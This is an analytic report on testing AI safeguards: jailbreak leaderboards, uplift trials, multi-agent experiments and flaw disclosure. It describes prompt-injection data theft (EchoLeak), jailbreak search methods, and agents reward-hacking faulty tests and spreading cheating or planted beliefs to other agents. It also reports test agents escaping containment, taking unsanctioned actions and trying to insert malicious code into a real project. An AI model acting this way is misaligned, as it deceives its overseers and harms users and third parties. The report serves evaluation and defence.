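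Commercial safeguards may not all fail as badly as these defences did. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately, while large developers combine several. The researchers also gave the attackers a lot of computing power, because the aim was to find out whether a defence could be broken, not how difficult that would be. A filter that fails against a determined expert may still stop many casual attackers.

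In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out that the worst behaviour testers find, however many prompts they try, is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. They propose also attacking the model by altering its weights or internal activity. In their experiments on small open-weight models, brief extra training usually brought out at least as much suppressed ability as the best prompts did. Such training could therefore give a cautious estimate of how well future prompts might work, although with a closed model only the developer, or a tester it trusts, could carry it out.

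### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models by attacking them all in the same way. The team built the attacks from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The team picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

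The test set contained 360 forbidden requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request for four models would have taken more than two million trials, so the team filtered them in stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests in each of the five areas. It advanced in an area if it worked on at least four.
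2. The survivors faced 24 new requests in that area and had to succeed on at least half.
3. The remaining combinations faced all 72 requests in that area. Those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

The short first stage misses few effective jailbreaks. If the trials are independent, a jailbreak that works 75% of the time would fail this stage only about 3% of the time.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
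|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search | About $58 | About $278 | None found | None found |

A jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one area. The random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology, even against Grok and Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to get harmful information from Grok in every area.

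On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. The random attacks and the expert's did best in the same areas, so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively.

FAR.AI estimates that an attacker using its methods would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, if one exists. The estimate is based on 1,000 random combinations, none of which succeeded. By the rule of three, this means that at most about 0.3% of the whole pool is likely to work, so an attacker would have to try more than 300 combinations on average. A lucky attacker could spend much less, and the estimate doesn't cover techniques from outside the pool.

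FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model because they would have cost too much to run at this scale. This probably explains much of the difference between its results and those of the AI Security Institute and the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which did get past the safeguards of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

#### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks can reliably get it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it with publicly described defences that some competitors already use, so failing shows that a developer has not kept up with those competitors. A model that passes may still be insecure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

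This seems a sensible use for it, because a government buyer needs a simple reason to reject the weakest products. But developers may train their models to resist the standard's 67 components and leave them vulnerable to other attacks, as happened with many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. Random recombination makes the test harder to memorise, but the components stay the same until FAR.AI updates them. The leaderboard also doesn't penalise refusals of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

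### Rerunning old attacks

Software engineers use regression tests to check that a change has not broken existing features. Developers can test safeguards in the same way, but they do not always do so. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The model refused every harmful request made directly, but a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes of effort.

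DeepSeek could have found this weakness by running one old attack before release. After release, it could not fix the copies people had already downloaded, so regression tests are most valuable before an open-weight release.

A new version can also improve in one area and get worse in another. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Timm and colleagues found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. A developer that published only the biology result would give a very misleading picture of the new version.

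Improvements may not last either. In another test, FAR.AI asked models, without a jailbreak, to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas, and many complied. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that newer versions tried to persuade users far less often, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI's later test of more recent models, found that GPT and Claude had improved but Gemini had got worse.

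Developers should therefore keep every attack that has worked and rerun all of them before each release and after each change to the safeguards. This takes little effort because nobody has to invent new attacks. But these tests can only reveal the return of old problems, so a perfect score is no reason to stop paying people to look for new ones.

### Mistakes in grading

Testers often collect far more answers than people can read, so they use other models as graders. These graders make mistakes, and some attacks can fool the grader as well as the model being tested. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

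FAR.AI used three automated graders to check whether an answer complied with the request, whether it was relevant and how much harmful content it contained. An attack counted as successful only if all three agreed. The team then labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had wrongly counted 2.3% of harmless answers as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

Those misses matter because a jailbreak must score at least 75% to count as universal. If the error rates were the same for every jailbreak, one that really worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%, and it would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. The error rates probably vary, and the graders may catch the clearest successes more often, but FAR.AI's counts for Grok and Gemini are likely to be too low.

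We know less about the graders' mistakes on the strongest models. The hand-labelled answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real jailbreak, so we cannot use them to estimate how often the graders would miss one.

#### What 15 conversations can show

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained a model as an attacker and had it hold 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Four of the 15 conversations (27%) ended in a jailbreak. Owiredu-Ashley warns that 15 conversations are too few to generalize from. A standard exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 55% for the attacker's true success rate.

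Comparisons between the models are even weaker. Claude failed in two of its five conversations, while Gemini and GPT each failed in one. One changed result could have erased this difference. The interval for Claude's failure rate runs from about 5% to 85%.

The same three models acted as judges, each scoring every answer from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An answer counted as a jailbreak if at least two judges gave it 4 or more. All three agreed on the four jailbreaks. They disagreed mainly about whether a refusal was flat or a softer one that acknowledged the topic, which did not affect the count. The judges could agree and be wrong, because models with similar training may make similar mistakes. Each model also judged its own answers, and the sample was too small to show whether this biased the scores.

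The attacker refused to write an attack three times, always in conversations with Gemini. Gemini therefore faced fewer attacks than the other models, which may have made it look safer than it was. Refusals can be a serious problem when the attacker is an ordinary model, because developers train these models to refuse harmful tasks. In Owiredu-Ashley's early trials, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

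### Comparing success rates, costs and expert hours

Testers mainly use three measures of how well safeguards resist attack. All of them can change even when the safeguards stay the same.

| Measure | What it tells a reader | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | How often a particular set of attacks works | The attacks, the forbidden requests and the grader |
| Cost per jailbreak | How much money a search takes | The model's price, the testers' software and their search method |
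| Expert hours | How long a skilled person needs to find a working attack | The person's skill, inside information and newly published techniques |

An attack success rate is precise if testers make enough attempts, and it works well for comparing models on the same day and for regression tests, where the attacks are supposed to stay the same. But over several years, a fixed set of attacks increasingly measures whether the developer has dealt with old problems. If testers keep adding new attacks, they can no longer tell how much of a change in the rate comes from the model.

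The cost of finding a jailbreak is easy to understand and shows whether an ordinary criminal could afford the attack, but it depends heavily on how it is calculated. For Grok 4.5 on cyber requests, FAR.AI reports a cost of $24 when it divides its spending by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker would spend $206 to find just one, allowing for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. The choice of method even changes which area looks weakest, since cyber is the cheapest by the simple average but the most expensive of the four areas where Timm and colleagues' method found a price. Costs also fall when a developer cuts its prices, even if the safeguards are just as strong.

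The number of hours experts need to break a model's safeguards is the best of these measures for comparisons over time. Experts adapt to whatever safeguards they face, as serious attackers do, so the test does not become obsolete when a developer blocks last year's jailbreaks. The 40-fold rise in effort that the AI Security Institute measured is therefore more informative than a fall in the success rate of a fixed list of attacks. But the hours must refer to a particular kind of harm, because they can differ widely. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

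Expert hours can mislead because they usually come from a few people, who may be lucky or unusually good, and because attackers improve over time. If experts needed six hours to break a model in January and two hours to break its successor in July, the new safeguards might be worse, or the experts might have learned better techniques. Testers can find out by asking new experts, who have not seen the January jailbreak, to attack both versions in July. If the old version now takes two hours as well, the attackers have improved and the new safeguards are probably no weaker than the old ones.

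## Controlled trials for harms that appear only in use

Red-teamers usually attack one system for a limited time and grade its answers. This works well for finding jailbreaks, but it can miss emergent harm, which depends on how many people use a system, how long they use it and what they connect it to. To find such harm early, testers have to recreate those conditions on a small scale without hurting anyone.

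### Why tests of one model miss some harms

Suppose a fraudster plants a fake helpline number for a bank on several websites, and a chatbot repeats it. A tester who checks one answer sees a minor factual error. But if 50,000 customers ask for the number in a month, the fraudster gets a steady supply of victims who think they are calling their bank.

Some harms also take time to appear. Vivek (2026) reports in *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots* that researchers bypassed major chatbots' biological safeguards through persistent conversations. An agent with a memory can read an instruction planted on a web page, save it as a note and act on it days later, after the page has changed.

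Combining models creates further gaps. A model that would refuse to write a threatening letter may still translate one that another model wrote. Agents also read each other's work, so one agent's bad behaviour can change what the others do.

Testers can study these harms with four kinds of trial:

| Design | Inputs | Comparison group | Outcome | When to stop | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
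| Staged release | A new version for a small random share of users | Users who keep the old version | Confirmed harm per user | Harm reaches a limit set in advance | Attackers may wait for the full release |
| Misuse trial | Volunteers, a model and a safe stand-in for a harmful task | Volunteers with only the internet | Share who complete the task | An accident, or work that turns dangerous | Results age quickly |
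| Simulated market or network | Many agents and one planted fault | The same agents without the fault | Share of agents affected | An agent reaches a real system | Simpler than real life |
| Supervised user trial | Consenting users doing real tasks | Similar users without the system | Errors, losses and complaints | The supervisor sees a serious risk | Few users, and perhaps no attackers |

### Staged release

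In a staged release, a developer turns on a new feature for some users and extends it to more users only if harm stays below a set limit. The size of the first stage matters a lot.

Suppose a developer wants to add memory to its email assistant. In a normal month, attackers steal the accounts of 2 in every 10,000 users, and the developer wants to know whether memory doubles that rate. (All the numbers are invented.)

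| Users with the new feature | Stop if thefts in a month reach | Chance of stopping if memory changes nothing | Chance of stopping if memory doubles thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 2% | 21% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

The small trial would probably miss the doubling. If the developer then gave the feature to 10 million users, about 2,000 more people would lose their accounts every month. The large trial would almost always detect the problem, typically after three weeks and 15 extra thefts. A very small first stage can therefore lead to much more harm later, even though it exposes fewer users at first.

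The calculation treats the normal rate of theft as known. In practice, the rate varies from month to month, so the developer has to compare the new feature with the old version over the same period, which takes even more users.

The comparison also fails if harm spreads from one group to the other. An assistant with the new feature might forward a poisoned invitation to a colleague of its user who still has the old version, and the colleague's loss would be counted against the old version. The developer can avoid most of this spread by assigning whole companies to one version or the other.

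Patient attackers are harder to deal with, because someone who finds a weakness while 1% of users have the feature has a good reason to keep quiet until everyone has it. The developer therefore needs to continue counting harms after the last stage and still be able to switch the feature off.

### Trials of whether a model helps people do harm

A jailbreak is more dangerous if the attacker can act on the answer. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Researchers can measure it by giving a random half of their volunteers access to a model and setting everyone the same task.

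#### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type that scientists use to deliver gene therapy.

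Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial came closer to measuring what someone could gain after getting past a developer's filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who graded their results did not know who had used a model.

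Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. Chance could easily explain that difference. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% in the internet group. They also tended to get further through each task before failing.

This is only mildly reassuring. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

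Results from computer-based tests are more worrying. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. One explanation for the difference from the laboratory trial is that laboratory work requires manual skills people can't learn from text. Participants in that trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation.

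But the models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one DNA assembly task. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the manual work may have been less of an obstacle than it first seemed. The researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the 2025 models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial today could well find a larger effect.

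#### A hacking trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial on hacking, which the AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND. Researchers gave 157 participants practice systems to break into, and half of the participants could use AI. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and included novices and people with technical skills.

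The differences were mostly too small to rule out chance. On the easiest of three multi-step challenges, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder challenges, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the early questions, which suggests that AI may draw in people who would otherwise have given up.

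The trial also showed that safeguards slowed real users down. Half of the people with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those people had to follow up three or more times. This delay is a benefit that an attack success rate would not measure.

These results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents built on models available in April 2026. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with very little human help. In the earlier trial, the human participants had used chatbots but carried out the attacks themselves. The practice systems had no defenders, so an agent might do worse against a company that monitors its network. Even so, a regulator who relied on the human trial in May would have badly underestimated what a novice could do.

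#### Small trials before a release

Some developers run quicker trials to inform a release decision. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and the data included a large outlier. The developer nonetheless concluded that neither model materially helps novices. Establishing that would have required a group without AI, because two models that help equally would also show no difference.

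Published results range from no significant uplift to the fourfold increase in the computer-based study, according to a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Some of this variation comes from study design. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that results depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they attempt. A five-hour planning exercise therefore cannot replace an eight-week laboratory trial, even if both concern viruses.

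### Trials with networks of agents

Researchers can introduce a fault into a simulated network and watch it spread without involving real users. In a simulated market, for instance, buyer and seller agents could trade with play money while one seller hides an instruction in its listings. The researchers would also run the same market without the instruction and compare the buyers' losses.

#### How cheating spreads

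*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the most thorough recent study of how misbehaviour spreads between AI agents. It examines reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Its 17 preregistered experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. None of the experiments included an attacker, so they do not show how well agents resist attack.

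Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade cheating. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size and the main outcome. Software flagged suspicious code, and AI graders then checked it without information about which condition the agent was in.

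When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' work, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests. Vaid varied what the record contained. Adding one cheat labelled as accepted raised cheating from 44% to 96% in that model and from 9% to 86% in an older one. The starting rate of 44% was high mainly because one sentence in the instructions told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

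Catching cheats did not reliably prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record, almost always labelled as rejected, went on to cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

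That last comparison may exaggerate how much cheating spreads between agents. Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours after the start, and a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads its neighbours to cheat too. The experiments that changed only the shared record are stronger evidence of cause and effect.

The results are still hard to dismiss, because a tester who examined one agent at a time would have seen very little cheating. They also suggest some defences that take little effort. When honest agents posted warnings in the networks, cheating reached only 12%, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and warning agents before a cheat is accepted.

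The effect also depends on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. In the networks, all the agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Every task involved programming. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so nobody yet knows how often cheating would start and spread without a planted example.

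#### How instructions spread

An attacker can use the same channels to pass on instructions. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one a belief to spread. That agent could only send messages. The team counted another agent as infected if its own memory file clearly advocated the belief at the end. The attack resembles prompt injection, except that infected agents also persuade others and leave notes for their future selves.

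Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. In one run, agents that had been writing code began discussing whales and set up a project to protect them. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or two Claude models. Beliefs spread much less when the infected agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. A short warning in the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely.

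Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, which seems fair for teams of six agents. An attacker with access to thousands of agents could make far more attempts, and only a few would need to reach an agent that controls money or passwords.

Test networks differ from real ones in ways that can make attacks look either easier or harder. *AgentWorm* (2026) used a replica of real agent software to study attacks that copy themselves between agents. These attacks would spread more slowly in live use, where agents would have other messages to process, people might notice a strange request, and some operators would have restricted what their agents can change. But the study's attacks used fixed wording, which a real attacker would adapt.

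### Trials with real users

Researchers need real users to study how people get tired, trust a friendly chatbot too much or ignore a warning, because simulated people do none of these things. Large trials are feasible. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* describes an experiment at Bocconi University in which more than 1,000 students worked on a real assignment. The researchers randomly assigned access to ChatGPT and training in critical thinking, then measured the quality and originality of the work. A safety trial could use the same design to test, for example, whether a warning label stops people from acting on planted false advice, provided that the researchers correct the advice before anyone relies on it.

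#### Regulatory sandboxes in the EU

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company tests a new system under a public authority's supervision before putting it on the market. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, the company and the authority first agree on a plan for a limited period of development and testing, which may include tests in real-world conditions. The authority advises the company on risks and the rules, and writes an exit report. It can suspend the tests temporarily or permanently if the company cannot reduce a significant risk.

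The company remains liable for any damage it does to other people, but it faces no administrative fines under the act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This arrangement is sensible because it encourages companies to show regulators their problems without leaving injured people uncompensated.

The AI Act's *Article 60* also allows companies to test high-risk systems on people outside a sandbox. This category includes many tools for hiring, education and law enforcement. A hiring assistant built on a language model could qualify, but a general chatbot usually would not. Since August 2026, the rules have also covered AI in certain regulated products, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

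The AI Act's *Article 61* requires companies testing a system outside a sandbox to obtain participants' free and informed consent before the test begins. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the company must date and document the consent and explain how participants can ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or ignored. Participants may leave at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. The European Commission's *Recital 141* justifies such protections by citing the possible consequences for the people involved.

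Few countries were ready to run sandboxes by the original deadline of 2 August 2026. In August 2025, only Spain had one in operation and 16 countries had announced no plans, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It also lets the AI Office run an EU-level sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include the best-known chatbots. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority.

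Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, but outsiders may learn little about how any language models among them behaved. An authority can publish an exit report only if the company agrees. National authorities must publish annual reports, or extracts from them, but the first isn't due until a year after a sandbox is set up.

A more basic limitation of sandboxes is that they operate before a system goes on the market. They could reveal that users trust a hiring assistant too much, but not that attackers have found a new way to manipulate it a year after its release.

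### What makes a trial safe

A trial can itself cause harm, as OpenAI's did when its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Good containment keeps an agent from reaching anything the testers are not prepared to see it damage. The AI Security Institute's cyber tests in July 2026 fell short of this standard. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against cyber misuse. They may have needed one of these measures for a realistic result, but using both left little to stop unsanctioned actions.

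Consent is easy to get from someone who volunteers to use a test system, but much harder to get from everyone else it affects. If a volunteer connects a trial assistant to her inbox, it will also read messages from her sister and her doctor, who haven't agreed to take part. The testers could give her a new account with made-up messages, or let the assistant read her real mail but not send or forward anything.

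Testers can limit the harm from an accident, for example by capping the number of participants, the length of the trial and the amount of money an agent can spend. They can also replace the dangerous part of a task, as Hong and colleagues did with their choice of virus. An ethics board approved their trial, and participants had to complete safety training before entering the laboratory. An advisory board that included biosecurity experts assessed the risks of publishing the results.

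Someone must also be responsible for stopping the trial. That person needs live information, the power to shut the system down and no stake in the launch date. The stopping rule should name an event or a number, such as any contact with an outside computer or 30 stolen accounts, because a team that has spent a year on a product can usually explain away a vague warning sign.

### Whether trials can keep up

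The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026). The money is a minor problem, since one widely used set of biology test questions cost an estimated $2.9 million. Time is a bigger problem because AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

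METR therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run on every model. If novices did much better in a trial than the quick tests had predicted, developers would have reason to trust the quick tests less. This seems more realistic than running a full trial for every release, although RAND's experience with hacking shows that even six months can be too long.

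The small scale of trials is harder to fix. A network of 256 agents may not behave like one with millions, and a trial with 150 people will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Models may also behave better when they detect a test, so an artificial trial can make a system look safer than it is. Staged releases avoid much of this problem because they involve ordinary use, but they put users at risk.

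METR's schedule also assumes that a developer can respond if a trial finds a problem months after release. A company that runs a closed model can tighten its safeguards then, but a company that publishes its model's weights needs the trial's result before it publishes them.

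## Flaw reports from outside researchers and how severity is scored

Invited testers work on questions that a developer or government sets. Other people also find flaws, including academics, hobbyists, and security firms looking for publicity. Incident laws do not require anyone to report a universal jailbreak with no known victim, so a developer may learn of one only if the person who found it chooses to send a flaw report.

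### From discovery to publication

Suppose a student finds wording that gets a chatbot to help with hacking. If she follows the custom in software security, she privately sends the developer steps to reproduce the result. The developer's staff triage the report, which means checking that the flaw is real and deciding how urgent it is. After they fix the flaw, she publishes her findings.

Software researchers who report a flaw usually set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the company has done nothing. The flaw normally gets a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so customers can check whether it affects them. If several companies' products share the flaw, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can notify them all and help them agree on a publication date. It has done this since 1988 (Barton-Cooper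 and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026).

The US National Vulnerability Database, which adds analysis to CVE entries, has such a large backlog that a government watchdog told NIST in May 2026 to produce a plan for clearing it. The plan was due on 25 July, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that there was no public confirmation that NIST had filed it.

Flaws in language models are also harder to handle than most software flaws, partly because a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If the student's wording succeeds on 3% of attempts, a reviewer who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing only refusals (0.97²⁰) and may close the report. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 5%. The student should say how many times she tried and how many attempts worked, and the developer should make a similar number of attempts before and after the repair.

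The reviewer may also be testing a different system from the one the reporter used. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that a useful report gives the model, its version, how the user accessed it and, since laws differ between countries, where the user was. Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

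A jailbreak can work on several companies' models even though the companies share no code. A student who finds one would have to contact each company herself, because recipients do not normally pass reports on.

A repair is also rarely complete, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 showed. For a jailbreak, "fixed" usually means the known versions no longer work. Even after a fix, the student can't be sure that publishing her method is safe, because a reader might adapt it.

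One advantage of models that run on a company's own servers is that a fix reaches every user at once. With installed software, customers may take months to install a patch, and attackers can use the published details of the flaw against those who haven't.

### EchoLeak, a report that worked

In January 2025, the security firm Aim Security found a prompt-injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's emails and documents. An outsider could email an employee hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering one of the employee's questions, it could send internal information to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a filter for such injections, but the researchers got past it.

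Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give the dates:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Aim Security builds a working demonstration and privately reports it to Microsoft |
| April | Microsoft has begun partial repairs |
| May | Microsoft completes the repair on its own servers |
| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory under the number CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Security publishes its research |

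Microsoft said that it knew of no attack on a customer and that customers did not need to do anything. Private reporting worked as it should, but Aim Security waited about five months in all. A 90-day deadline would have expired by 1 May at the latest, probably before the repair was complete. If a criminal had found the same flaw in February, Microsoft's customers would have had no warning.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's repair included removing some links and images from outside content and letting customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. These changes make it harder for stolen data to leave, but they do not give the model a reliable way to tell an instruction from the text it is reading.

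In June, the same month the Copilot flaw was published, researchers reported a similar one to OpenAI. When ChatGPT's research agent was connected to a Gmail account, it could follow hidden instructions in an email and send private data to an attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged in September that it was resolved, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Because the data left from OpenAI's servers, a victim's own security software might not have detected the theft. If other developers had received a confidential notice about the Copilot flaw in January, they could have started looking for the same weakness in their own products five months earlier.

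### The case for safe harbor and shared reports

Looking for jailbreaks means trying to make a model do forbidden things, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They also wrote that some researchers avoided the most sensitive topics or shared results only with close contacts. Their account came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, so it does not show how common the problem was. It is plausible, though, because a researcher who loses an account may lose access for all her other work.

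Researchers have proposed two kinds of protection for outside testers. Under a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Under a technical safe harbor, it promises not to suspend their accounts. Testers need both, because someone whose account is suspended can no longer log in to test the model, even if the company has promised not to sue.

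Attackers could claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies either let trusted universities or nonprofits approve research accounts or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Prior approval would be safer for dangerous topics but could shut out talented hobbyists. An appeals process would let anyone take part, but reviewers would have to infer users' intentions from the logs.

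A company's promise also cannot bind prosecutors. Under US Department of Justice guidelines, prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but the definition of that research concerns security flaws. Longpre and colleagues had to broaden it to include other unwanted behaviour, such as a chatbot producing hate speech. Some material, notably sexual images of children, is illegal to possess for any reason. Only one of the 12 reporting systems in the FLARE-AI survey included instructions for researchers on what to do if a model produced such material.

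A follow-up paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed standard report forms and a body that passes each report to every developer it affects, as well as legal protection. Standard forms would help because existing ones vary widely, from 7 to 53 fields in the FLARE-AI survey of 12 reporting systems. Only three of those systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

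The team's reporting tool is also called FLARE-AI. A reporter fills in six required fields, and the form adds others only when relevant. The tool then suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. When the tool launched in July 2026, however, it could deliver reports directly to only a few organisations.

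One of its routes sends reports to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts at CERT/CC review each report, coordinate disclosure with the affected companies if they think it necessary, and can issue CVE numbers. This would give jailbreaks a neutral coordinator, as software flaws already have, but CERT/CC cannot make a developer fix anything.

### Which companies accept reports

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of the AI companies it studied specified which AI problems they would accept reports about. Another 44% had disclosure policies that did not mention AI, and 39% either dismissed reports of AI problems or had no way to receive them.

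The largest developers usually accept reports of conventional security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Prompt injections that steal data often count as security flaws, as EchoLeak did. Jailbreaks often do not count, so a company's existing safe harbor may not protect people who report them.

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific programmes for jailbreaks in August 2026:

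| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic, the same weapons | Accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement | Yes | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic, hacking with Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No | Yes, after agreeing on the timing |

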